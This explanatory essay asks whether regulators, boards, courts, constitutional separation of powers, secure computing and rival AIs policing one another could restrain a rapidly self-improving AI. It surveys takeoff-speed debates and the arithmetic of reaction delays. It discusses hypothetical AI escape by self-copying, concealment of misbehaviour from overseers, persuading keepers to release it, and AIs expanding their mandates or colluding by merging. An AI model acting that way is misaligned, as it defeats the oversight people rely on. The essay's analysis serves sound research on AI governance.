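# Can human checks and balances restrain a single, rapidly improving AI?

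## What checks and balances do, and why speed matters

Checks and balances let several holders of power observe, block or correct one another. For example, a president can veto a bill, a court can strike down a decree, and an auditor can refuse to sign a company's accounts. James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, gave the idea its best-known defence, and free societies now apply it well beyond government. Since the 2000s, people who study advanced AI have argued about whether it would work on a machine. Much of the doubt concerns speed, because an AI that could improve itself might do so too quickly for anyone with the power to stop it to act before it escaped human control.

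Suppose a company's newest AI has begun to do the company's AI research, and each version it helps build does that research better than the last. This is called recursive self-improvement. The company's board can order a shutdown. A regulator can suspend the work if the law gives it that power, and a court can issue an injunction once somebody brings a case. Rival companies can't order the company to stop, but they can build AI good enough to compete with the first one or defend against it.

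Any check, whether a regulator, a board or a court, has to take four steps before it makes a difference: notice that something has changed, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act. Suppose a regulator learns of a change from a routine report that arrives two months later. Its staff need another month to work out whether the jump in test scores is a fluke or the start of a trend. Settling on an order over the objections of the company's lawyers takes two more months, and enforcing it takes one, so the regulator's reaction time is six months. The board is probably quicker because it is closer to the engineers, though it also has the most revenue to lose. The court can't start until someone else has noticed the change.

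Ordinary software is already faster than people at the first step. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling advanced AI, cites the 2010 "flash crash", when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. It also gives figures for computer worms, including Slammer, which infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Neither the trading programs nor Slammer had anything like general intelligence.

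The later steps can fail even when there is plenty of time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares the problem with climate change, but grants that harm from an AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments took the subject up at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Noticing and understanding the problem didn't lead to action, and decades later it was still getting worse.

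A check must also still be strong enough to work when it is applied. A lab that catches its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, one of Carlsmith's examples, can shut it down. If the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, a shutdown order may achieve very little. During any delay, the AI is getting harder to stop, and its misbehaviour may be getting harder to detect. More capable systems can better predict which kinds of misbehaviour people will catch, so Carlsmith expects fewer warning signs as capability rises, whether or not the underlying problem has gone away.

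### How fast is "fast"?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff is one too quick for outside institutions to respond. Writers give very different figures for how fast that is. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

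The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started out near the fast end, writing in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) that "fast" meant weeks or hours. Ten days later he allowed that a two-year takeoff would support the argument just as well. He reasoned that human timescales are the wrong measure. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^17 in two years, and there is no special reason for a self-improving machine to finish growing at a point on that scale that suits us.

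The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in that debate, replied to the concession that if the AI became visible after one year of a two-year takeoff, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but "is hardly unheard-of". Both were talking about when outsiders would notice the AI, which determines how long they have to respond. If they discover a two-year takeoff in month 23, they have one month left.

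Sotala and Yampolskiy allow longer still, calling a takeoff "hard" if an AI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. Earlier writers had set the limit at months, but they extended it because even a few years might be too little time for society to react properly. Defining the term by what institutions can manage seems right, but it means that two people who both predict a "fast takeoff" may disagree about its length by a factor of many thousands. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of Yudkowsky's dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, shows that even one person's forecast can vary widely. It gives Yudkowsky's range as a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

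The speed of takeoff determines which checks are worth discussing. If takeoff lasts hours or days, existing institutions have effectively no time to impede the AI, according to Bostrom's case as summarized in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which then argues against it. Only something already in place, such as an automatic shutoff, could help. Over two years, a board could meet many times, a court could hear a case, and a legislature might even pass a law, though they may not do so. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force decisions much faster than human institutions are suited to make them, with no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

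Institutions can react faster if they do some of the work early. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that annual assessments would be too slow if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s. They want faster monitoring, and triggers for reassessment that governments fix in advance, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger lets governments do part of the understanding and deciding before an emergency, but it doesn't help them act faster once they have decided. The researchers also concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, events may overtake much of the preparation anyway.

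### Speed, concentration and feedback

A fast takeoff need not put one AI in charge. Carlsmith separates several things that people tend to run together:

- Fast takeoff: AI goes from a lower level of capability to a much higher and riskier one very rapidly.
- Discontinuous takeoff: it makes that climb much faster than past trends would have predicted.
- Concentrated takeoff: one actor, possibly the AI itself, ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else.
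- Intelligence explosion: AI speeds up the building of better AI, and the feedback makes growth explosive for at least a while.
- Recursive self-improvement: one particular system repeatedly improves itself. (Many writers use the phrase more loosely, for any AI that does the work of building better AI.)

Speed, feedback and concentration can each occur without the others. Suppose researchers find a much better AI program when the world already has a great deal of cheap computing power. They could run thousands or millions of copies almost at once, which would be very fast but involve no feedback. Or a state could pull ahead of its rivals over thirty years, which would be concentrated without being fast. Feedback can also fade, or be shared among many AIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an argument by the writer J. Storrs Hall that a lone AI would do better to trade than to spend its resources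 improving itself, but that a community of AIs trading with one another might improve rapidly together and leave humans behind.

Which checks and balances fail depends on both how fast AI improves and how concentrated the progress is. If a takeoff is fast but spread over many companies, courts and regulators may act far too late, while rivals still restrain one another. If it is slow but concentrated, rivals can't act as a check, but courts and legislatures have time to respond.

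Rivalry among AIs may not protect people, though. Humans could still lose their say in a multipolar world, where several AIs, companies or states stay close enough in power to restrain each other. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, which don't benefit from the fact that no single human or institution rules the world.

### The argument that checks fail

The case against relying on human checks comes down to four premises.

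1. **One AI can improve very fast.** Measurements of the pace of AI progress bear on this directly. So does the claim that slow physical experiments would hold back even a very clever machine.
2. **It gains a decisive strategic advantage before others can react.** This means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. Hanson and Yudkowsky fought mainly over this premise, also called the single-takeover premise. It divides the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional forecast that includes an AI takeover, from the reply by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. States that threaten to disable a rival's AI project are trying to make it false.
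3. **The AI is misaligned**, meaning that it pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. *AI 2027* assumes this in its takeover ending, and outside evaluators who examine a company's models look for evidence of it.
4. **No check installed beforehand holds it.** Constitutional separation of powers is the main precedent for thinking that one might. Proposals for AIs that police one another, for permissions that an AI must obtain before each step, and for agreed caps on capability are all attempts to build such a check. Outside evaluators test the safeguards that companies already have.

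If all four premises hold, the AI ends up beyond human control. A defender of checks and balances has to refute only one, but that is harder than it sounds because the premises support each other. Faster improvement makes it more plausible that the AI gets a decisive lead, and it also means that a safeguard designed for last year's model has to withstand a more capable one.

Premise 2 is hard to judge even with hindsight. Commenters under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have, by attacking Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had just survived losing a very large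 part of its territory, its army and most of its factories.

Showing that premise 1 or 2 is false would not refute every argument for AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument, for example, has six premises and does not assume that takeoff will be fast or concentrated. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

### The arithmetic of delay

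If an AI's capability doubles every *d* months and an institution takes *R* months to react, the AI's capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(R/d) by the time the check takes effect. The first column of results is for a regulator that takes six months to react.

| Capability doubles every | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
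| Month | 64 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Week | 67 million | 20 | 2 |

With yearly doubling the regulator's slowness hardly matters. With weekly doubling it is facing something that bears no relation to what it first noticed.

If a check starts out strong enough to stop an AI *m* times as capable as the present one, it stays strong enough for *d* × log₂(*m*) months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. A thousandfold margin is about ten doublings, which take ten years at the slowest rate in the table and ten weeks at the fastest. Multiplying the margin by another thousand adds only the same amount of time again. Cutting the reaction time helps more. If the regulator reacts in three months instead of six, the AI's growth before the regulator reacts falls from 64-fold to 8-fold at the monthly rate, and from 67 million-fold to about 8,000-fold at the weekly rate.

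The same calculation applies to a race between companies. If two companies improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead, the leader's AI is 1.2 times as capable with yearly doubling, 8 times with monthly doubling and about 8,000 times with weekly doubling. This illustrates Carlsmith's worry that when progress speeds up, a shorter lead can give a larger advantage. But the ratio stays constant as long as the follower keeps pace, so rivals are in a better position than a regulator whose powers don't grow.

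The formula assumes a steady doubling time, but there are reasons to expect it to change. Growth would slow if feedback ran out, and it could also speed up after a reassuring start. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider AI research that people and machines do together, with the human part as the bottleneck. Cutting the human part to half at most doubles the pace, which might not alarm anyone. Cutting it from half to 1% could then make development ninety-nine times faster, they write. (The correct figure is fifty, if the machines' part takes no time at all, but that is still a large jump.) An institution that set its reaction time by the early years would then react too slowly.

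"Capability" is also only a stand-in here. Nobody has a single scale for measuring how capable an AI is, and even on such a scale, 64 times the capability would not mean 64 times the power. An AI may also need computers, money, factories and the results of experiments that can't be sped up. Carlsmith adds that beating the best individual humans is different from beating the best human organisations equipped with the best available technology, including other AIs. He also notes that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the AI.

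Christiano, commenting in Grace's discussion, gave rough numbers for a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing everyone else's. But Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

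## The comparison with constitutional separation of powers

The framers of the US constitution faced an earlier version of this problem, because they wanted an institution strong enough to govern everyone but still under control. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that written limits on each branch of government would not hold by themselves, so the branches had to hold one another to them. Each branch needed "a will of its own", so its members should have little say in appointing the members of the others and should not rely on them for their pay. Madison also wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that whoever ran a branch needed both the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them.

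The separation of powers does not require virtuous rulers. Madison observed that if men were angels, they would need no government. His approach appeals to people who worry about AI because nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI will have good aims, and he offered a way to live with powerful actors whose aims are bad.

Madison expected the legislature to dominate the other branches, so he wanted to split it into two houses and strengthen the executive. He was wary of giving the executive an absolute veto, which a president might be too timid to use on ordinary occasions and might abuse on extraordinary ones. His general rule was that the defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack", which is hard to follow if the danger from a rapidly improving AI doubles every few months.

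Madison also worried about majorities that oppress minorities, and he compared two remedies. One was a power independent of everyone, such as a hereditary monarch, but it might side with the oppressors or turn on both parties. The same objection applies to putting one well-meaning AI in charge of keeping the peace. He preferred the other remedy, a society with so many separate interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. This works best in a large country, and he thought Rhode Island would be too small to manage it alone. By that standard, a world with a handful of leading AI companies seems to have too few separate interests.

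The design depends on several conditions that he could mostly take for granted:

- The rivals are close enough in strength that dividing the strongest and fortifying the weakest can even things up.
- They can understand one another's actions. Madison wanted each person's private interest to be a "centinel over the public rights", and a sentinel has to recognise an attack.
- Rulers depend on a great many other people, both for votes and for carrying out orders.
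- Elections and courts have time to work. He was guarding against "a gradual concentration" of power.

A rapidly improving AI could upset all four, but writers on AI still borrow the design. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a "Madisonian architecture" that would share power among AI, people, states and enterprises, partly through impact assessments with a local veto. *AgentCity* (2026) applies the separation of powers inside a population of AI agents, some of which legislate while others execute or adjudicate. The legislators can see how well the work went but not the executors' internal state, and the adjudicators can see the records but can't command anyone. Humans set the rules for judging the agents, and the agents settle budgets and deadlines. Software enforces these boundaries, so they last only as long as the agents can't break the software.

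### Civilisation as an existing superintelligence

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann worked out the comparison at greater length in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), a paper for the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. The paper opens with the passage about angels. Its central claim is that civilisation is already a superintelligence made up of people and machines.

They support this with a thought experiment in which something sits in a box, receives problems through a window and is rewarded for solutions. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A person in the box will solve many more kinds of problem, and an industrial civilisation vastly more again. If we measure intelligence by the ability to solve problems set from outside, civilisation is far more intelligent than any individual. Machines already supply part of that intelligence, and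 their share will grow.

Civilisation has no single goal. Peterson and colleagues describe it as a network of people, organisations and programs that make requests of one another and mostly comply because both sides expect to gain. As a result, civilisation tends, imperfectly, towards changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. They propose adding advanced AIs with many different owners and purposes to this network, so that no AI could dominate and most would do best by cooperating.

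Bostrom and Yudkowsky concentrated on giving the first superintelligence the right goal. Peterson and colleagues object that, before the technology arrived, its designers would have to work out what humanity really wants, a problem philosophers have failed to solve in thousands of years. They also object on political grounds that an AI with an excellent goal and no rivals would still be a benevolent dictator. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they think we should ask whether there must be a single ruler at all, rather than "Who should rule?"

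Peterson and colleagues read the framers of the US constitution as trying to avoid the worst government, a tyranny, rather than to produce the best one, and they recommend the same modest aim for AI. They judge that the constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years, which is too generous because that period includes the Civil War. They also admit that the framers had an easier job in one respect, because the framers could draw on long experience of human nature and institutions. The idea had some influence in the AI industry. They report that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had looked to Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention for guidance, and that in 2015 he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor.

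A fast takeoff is the hard case for this plan, and Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that it is more likely than a slow one. In a slow takeoff, AIs would probably arrive gradually and be controlled by many different groups, and civilisation as a whole would stay more intelligent than any of them. For a fast takeoff, Peterson and colleagues argue that anyone with enough control over the first superintelligence to choose its goal should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could spread the breakthrough among many AIs instead.

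This has some force against Bostrom, but it doesn't help if nobody has that much control. Keeping many AIs in balance is also a different task from setting one system's goal. One team might set a goal before switching its system on, but a balance requires other teams to have comparable systems soon afterwards, and somebody must prevent the first team from exploiting its lead. Peterson and colleagues recognise this danger when they discuss nanotechnology. They would like rival powers to deploy a shared defence system simultaneously, but they "see no simple answer" to the risk that one side will be ready first and attack.

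Their historical evidence also has a gap. They argue that corporations and states are already superintelligences, so civilisation has already survived several at once. They mention Yudkowsky's objection that such bodies still work at human speed on any task that people can't divide among themselves, but they don't think it matters much. If the worry is that an AI will move too fast, surviving slow superintelligences is weak evidence of safety.

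Peterson and colleagues consider checks and balances worth the delay and inefficiency they cause in government, because they also lower the risk of disaster. This reasoning holds when the powerful party has to wait, as a president does when he needs Congress's consent to spend money. But gridlock does not slow an AI that needs nobody's consent, and it does slow the people trying to stop the AI.

### Why the plan needs secure computers

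An AI that can break into other computers can ignore any rule those computers enforce. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat secure computing as a precondition for their approach. They favour capability-based security, a technique from the 1960s in which a program can use only the files, devices and connections it holds explicit permission for. A calendar program with no permission to open bank records can't open them, even if an attacker has taken it over.

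Their best example in 2017 was seL4, a small operating-system core whose security rests on a mathematical proof. It had also withstood a full-scale simulated attack. A sound proof holds however clever the attacker is, so it doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, as ordinary safeguards do. If people could finish building such systems before advanced AI arrived, even a very fast takeoff wouldn't weaken them.

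The proof still depends on its assumptions. One assumption for seL4 is that the chip works as its designers described, but somebody may have built a trapdoor into it. Peterson and colleagues suggest running an openly published processor design on reprogrammable chips, with a different random layout on each, so that no single trapdoor would work on most of them. But this would make the processor at least ten times slower, and they think a 3% slowdown is usually enough to prevent wide adoption.

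By their own account, getting people to use secure systems is harder than inventing them. Most of the techniques have existed for decades, while a multi-trillion-dollar industry has grown on foundations that nobody can secure. They expect that a major attack would only make companies invest more in the methods that had just failed. They see more hope in cryptocurrency networks such as Ethereum, where attackers soon destroy anything weak. But a secure platform doesn't make the programs on it secure. Hackers took about $60 million from the DAO, an early program on Ethereum, by exploiting a known bug, and the community then created a new version of the network in which the theft hadn't happened.

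People are another weak point. Bostrom warned that an AI on secure hardware might talk its keepers into letting it out. Peterson and colleagues can't rule this out, but find such gullibility implausible and suggest experiments to measure it. Their response seems too casual, given how much of the plan would fail if they were wrong.

### AI as many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also rejects the premise that a single AI will take over. Peterson and colleagues want many AI agents with different purposes, but Drexler doubts that highly capable AI needs to be an agent. He expects it to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do bounded tasks. Together, they could do almost anything, including develop new services.

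Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system could have superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering and still do nothing but translate. AI research can likewise be divided among specialized systems, with one searching for better designs, another testing them and a third monitoring finished products. Together, these systems can speed up their own improvement without any one of them rewriting itself. Drexler therefore accepts recursive self-improvement in this looser sense, but denies that it must produce a single AI that outpaces the rest.

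If Drexler is right, there are more ways to apply checks and balances. AI services can compete and check each other's work for faults, and people can use them to build defences before a dangerous agent appears. Drexler also argues that human oversight needn't slow research much, because people can guide and monitor the work without taking part in its fastest loop.

But even if AI is divided into services, one company or state could own most of them, and might then take over even if no AI did. Drexler allows that accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities strongly, and that AI could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage. He also warns that the services would make dangerous agents easier to build. Large language models have since made the world look less like his picture than it did in 2019. He expected broad ability to come mainly from combining specialised systems, but a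 single general model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers readily turn such models into agents.

### When overseers can't follow

Madison's design could fail even in a slow takeoff if people no longer understood what they were supposed to be checking. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. A citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion with enough effort. Legislators who employ a few economists can tell whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target.

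To see what happens without that likeness, Rost imagines a superintelligence to which people have given limited authority. It might check compliance with treaties, for example, while human governments kept all their other powers. They could override or dissolve it, and they would have to renew its mandate periodically. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job, which makes this a much milder test than an AI that seizes power. If people can't oversee the cooperative AI because they can't understand it, they are unlikely to do better with one that hides its aims.

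Rost judges the arrangement on six dimensions, and tries each of them first on an existing institution.

| Dimension | What it asks | Existing example | Verdict for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens accept the grounds for its authority? | A secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see its reasons, make it answer for them and penalise it? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
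| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators with six-month terms | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' right to object to EU proposals | Structural failure that better design might repair |
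| Institutional resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might repair |

Four of the six fail structurally, that is, however engineers build the system. Rost thinks better design could repair the other two, subsidiarity and resilience. Several AIs that checked one another would remove the single point of failure, and an independent body could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate.

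Those limits would be under constant pressure. Legislatures might give the AI one task after another because it had done the last one well. In an emergency, it might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards. Complicated problems also have unclear boundaries, so the AI could often find a reason to expand its role. In this way, people could lose control lawfully and with majority support, without a fast takeoff or a seizure of power.

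A formal right to object may not help much. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to an EU proposal on the right to collective action, the first time enough had objected to force a review. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments. Rost concludes that the objection succeeded only because the politics already favoured withdrawal.

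Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair. Non-domination, an idea Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, means that nobody has an unchecked power to interfere with you, even a power they never use. People can usually narrow the mandate of an institution that dominates them or replace its officials, but such reforms don't remove domination that comes from the AI's greater ability. On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to read an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could read every step and still not follow it. Better tools might fix opacity, and he accepts that his verdict would change substantially if opacity turned out to be the whole problem.

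### Checks that fail together

A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to a parliamentary committee, and politicians can replace its governor if they don't like the answers, so one check makes up for the weakness of another. But Rost points out that all these checks rely on somebody outside the bank being able to judge how well it is doing. Citizens would need that ability to assess a superintelligence's reasons, auditors to assess its performance, and opponents to contest its decisions. If they lose it, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all weaken at once.

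Suppose three inspectors each miss one dangerous change in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same change only once in a thousand cases. But if they all miss the same changes because none of them understands the system, the three together will miss one in ten, as many as a single inspector would.

This is a problem for Peterson and colleagues, who list six ways of keeping an agent in line. People can select it carefully, inspect its workings, limit its permissions, explain requests clearly, reward cooperation and monitor the effects. They expect the combination to be strong because each technique makes up for weaknesses in the others. But selecting, inspecting and monitoring all need an overseer who can tell good behaviour from bad, so on Rost's account they would probably fail together. Limits on permissions don't depend on the overseer understanding the agent,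 which makes secure computing even more important to their plan. Rost also considers constraints that no amount of intelligence could get around, and notes that nobody has demonstrated any that would hold a superintelligence.

Rost's result may simply reflect how he set up the test. He takes his dimensions largely from democratic theory, which assumes citizens who can follow the argument, and applies them to something he defines as beyond human ability. He replies that the same dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions, so he hasn't rigged them. This only partly answers the objection, because people can in principle understand all of those institutions. But the point about shared dependence doesn't need democratic premises, since a dictator who couldn't understand an AI would have just as much trouble controlling it.

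Rost studies a single AI because it is the simplest case, and says that several AIs with different objectives might do better on resilience and non-domination. The science-fiction writer David Brin's proposal for rival AIs is based on that hope.

### Staff who can refuse

The presidents and generals Madison had in mind needed other people to carry out their orders. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a short book on democracy and AI, argues that this need provides much of the restraint we usually credit to constitutions. Officials can blow the whistle, engineers can quit, and soldiers can refuse to fire on civilians. One of the book's examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to treat a warning of American missiles as real. Oversight committees also depend on such people to carry out their decisions and tell them when others are ignoring those decisions. If obedient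 AIs did all the work, a committee could keep meeting and voting without affecting anything.

This argument concerns an obedient AI, not a misaligned one. The more reliably it obeys, the fewer people a would-be tyrant needs. An AI company that makes its systems obedient could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making a takeover by its own leaders or by a government easier.

Automation would also remove an economic restraint, since even a selfish dictator needs doctors, workers and soldiers today. Peterson and colleagues raise a similar concern. They think civilisation serves people because people have something to offer in exchange, and that advanced AI may leave human skills with little or no value. They suggest giving everyone an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, with most of it in trust at first, so that people would own capital even if they couldn't earn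 wages. But a share is worth something only while somebody enforces the owner's rights, so this remedy relies on the checks it is meant to support.

Fisher wants to strengthen the weaker branches of government, Congress and the courts, with AI of their own. By law, Congress would have AI as strong as the executive's and as much total computing power. Its AI would monitor all of the executive AI's inputs and outputs, including its reasoning. If Congress found a violation, it could suspend payment for the executive's computing. It would have to act fast, he says, because a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of damage. If AI made society move ten times as fast, he points out, one four-year presidential term would be like forty years in power.

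This plan is very Madisonian, and it deals with an AI's speed and strength better than with the problem of understanding what the AI is doing. Members of Congress would have to trust their own AI's account of the other AI's actions. If the two AIs shared a flaw, perhaps because the same company had built them, the checks would fail together in the way Rost describes. Suspending payment also works only if whoever runs the computers obeys. In a cautionary story that Fisher includes in the book, the government runs its AI in a sealed-off part of the data centres, where even the company that made it can't see what it is doing.

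He also wants AIs to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers must, but this safeguard could be fragile. In the same story, a general complains that the AI keeps rejecting orders, and the few people with the necessary access retrain it to comply without anyone else noticing. To get the same result from a human army, the general would have to persuade or replace thousands of soldiers. Engineers might try to make an AI's refusals impossible to remove, but then nobody could correct it if it refused the wrong things.

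Competition between countries makes such checks harder to maintain. Fisher argues that a free society spreads its computing power over millions of people's needs, while a dictatorship could direct nearly all of its computing power towards weapons. Free countries might then have to centralise theirs in self-defence, and a later leader could misuse what they had built. The multitude of interests that Madison counted on to protect liberty could be a military weakness in this kind of race.

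The AI that does the checking must also be checked. Fisher proposes that people vet the first AIs and those AIs vet their successors, with systems from several independent companies auditing one another in case the vetting fails at one step. He thinks this process must begin while people still build AI themselves, because whistleblowers and the other informal restraints can protect only its first steps. In 2025 he warned that this period might end very soon.

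## Proposals for AIs that police one another

Like Fisher, the science-fiction writer David Brin wants AIs to watch one another, but he relies on rivalry rather than law. He calls the method "reciprocal accountability". Competitors follow the same rules, and each gains by exposing the others' mistakes and cheating. Together they find faults that no single overseer would have known to look for.

Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, lists five arenas in which rivals already police one another, if imperfectly: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. A company can win customers by telling them what is wrong with a competitor's product. A scientist can build a career on showing that a famous result was wrong. Lawyers look for flaws in the other side's evidence, and opposition parties look for flaws in a government's record. Few of these people need to be unusually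 virtuous, but someone must enforce the rules, and their audience must be able to tell good criticism from bad.

Brin distrusts the main alternative, which is to teach AIs good values. He argues that priests and philosophers have preached to the powerful for thousands of years, and the worst of the powerful ignored them. He expects that an AI with built-in ethical rules would eventually learn to interpret them like a lawyer. He also doubts that any country will renounce AI or regulate it tightly until a disaster forces it to. He therefore proposes countering one dangerously clever AI by building others that are just as clever and have their own reasons to stop it from taking over.

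People could keep some influence in such a world by choosing sides among the rival AIs. We would be slower and less intelligent than they are, but if we still had resources they wanted, our support might decide which of them prevailed, and each would have a reason to warn us about the others' tricks. Brin admits that this "sounds iffy" and asks whether anyone can think of another source of leverage.

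His appeal to nature is less persuasive. He points out that some species have multiplied out of control and that competition eventually brought ecosystems back into balance. But an ecosystem can recover even if some of its species die out, and the worry about AI is that humans would be among them.

### What rivalry would require

*Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) sets three conditions for AIs to police one another. The most powerful AIs must be separate individuals, because they can't be rivals if one corporation or politburo controls them all. They must earn rewards, such as memory or processing power, for "tattling" on each other. And an AI that grows while behaving well should reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, so that none becomes too big for fair competition.

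These conditions conflict. If an AI earns computing power by informing on others, the one that does it best may become the AI that everyone else has most reason to fear. Splitting it into smaller AIs would address its size, but they would start with the same aims and blind spots and might have little reason to inform on each other. Rewarding accusations also encourages false ones, so somebody has to judge which are true. If the evidence is too complicated for people to follow, the judge will have to be another AI.

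One of Brin's readers worried that competition would turn into an arms race. Brin agreed that competitive games need rules and referees, and said that politics exists to supply them. He also accepted that some AI would try to cheat, perhaps in a way he couldn't imagine, but said that at some point you must trust your children. This is a large concession, because the scheme's appeal was that it didn't depend on trust.

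He has since added registration. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, he wants every AI agent to carry a unique digital licence and "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones on our behalf. Vitalik Buterin makes a related case for spreading defensive technology widely. Accountability requires some way of telling which agent did what, and software is easy to copy and rename. A licence wouldn't stop an AI that had escaped onto other people's computers, but it might help law-abiding AIs recognise that it had escaped.

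Brin became more specific about what could go wrong in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects AIs to have no trouble dividing themselves into independent units, since they could do so whenever they liked, but they may find it hard to stay divided. Units that can merge or share everything they know at any moment may not sincerely compete. He also writes that "some entity" has to make the regulations, because every competitive system quickly falls apart without them.

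Brin imagines that AIs might set up a referee, a kind of "overmind" with a very light touch, just strong enough to keep the competition fair. They would do so because they could see that open, competitive societies have been far more creative than hierarchies, and that one such society had created them. He may be right, but a referee strong enough to restrain every competing AI could itself become the single ruler that Brin wants to avoid, and he expects it to be gentle because he finds the argument for gentleness convincing.

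In the same post, Brin complains that none of the people rushing to build AI seem to have considered his method. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) calls it the only method that ever tamed human predators. He is wrong that others have overlooked it. Sam Altman expressed the same hope in 2015, and several AI researchers had proposed mutual policing before that. Brin has, however, kept working on the idea. He published a book, *AIlien Minds*, in March 2026 and has updated it almost monthly because he thinks an ordinary publisher's schedule would have left it hopelessly obsolete. Legislators writing the rules for competing AIs would also struggle to keep up, and few of them can amend a law every month.

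### One well-built AI or many rivals?

Around 2009, readers of an online forum about rationality and AI discussed one of Brin's essays, and several were scathing. Brin had imagined great minds competing vigorously under civil rules. In the most useful objection, one commenter pointed out that this works only if the AIs don't use force against each other, so their designers would already have to know how to build in that restraint. Anyone who could do that reliably for a whole population of AIs could presumably do it for one.

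Another commenter thought that AIs with slightly different ideas of what is good for people might be unable to coexist. If an AI believes its job is to protect humanity from badly designed AIs, and that its own design is the right one, it has a reason to destroy the others. Human zealots sometimes reason this way too, but they rarely have the means to act on it worldwide.

The discussion then turned to which political arrangement, if any, could leave people safer with "fragmented squabbling AIs" than with a single AI built as carefully as possible. Someone answered "None" and compared the question to asking how to move your legs to walk faster than a jet plane. A critic objected that this answer dismissed a tremendously important question without evidence and claimed a certainty that nobody could have. The critic wrote that it would have been reasonable to say such a system might be impossible.

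The comparison assumes that somebody has a jet plane. If one carefully built AI had a 5% chance of turning out well and a society of rivals had a 10% chance, the rivals would be the better bet, even though both plans would be terrible. Neither the comparison nor the critic's protest supplies those numbers. The protest shows only that "None" needed an argument, and the objection about restraint comes closer to being one.

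The same critic doubted that people understand their own checks and balances well enough to copy them. The critic wrote that we don't know how to design a government that won't decay into a two-party system, and added, "We want more than 2 AIs." With only two, the competition would end if one defeated the other or if they made a deal.

### Societies and chains of overseers

Sotala and Yampolskiy analysed these ideas more carefully than either Brin or his critics. They begin with proposals to bring AIs gradually into human society. Robin Hanson, for example, suggested a legal framework that both AIs and humans would find worth upholding. If AIs respected property rights, people could live on what they already owned, much as retired people do now, even though younger workers could in principle band together and take their savings.

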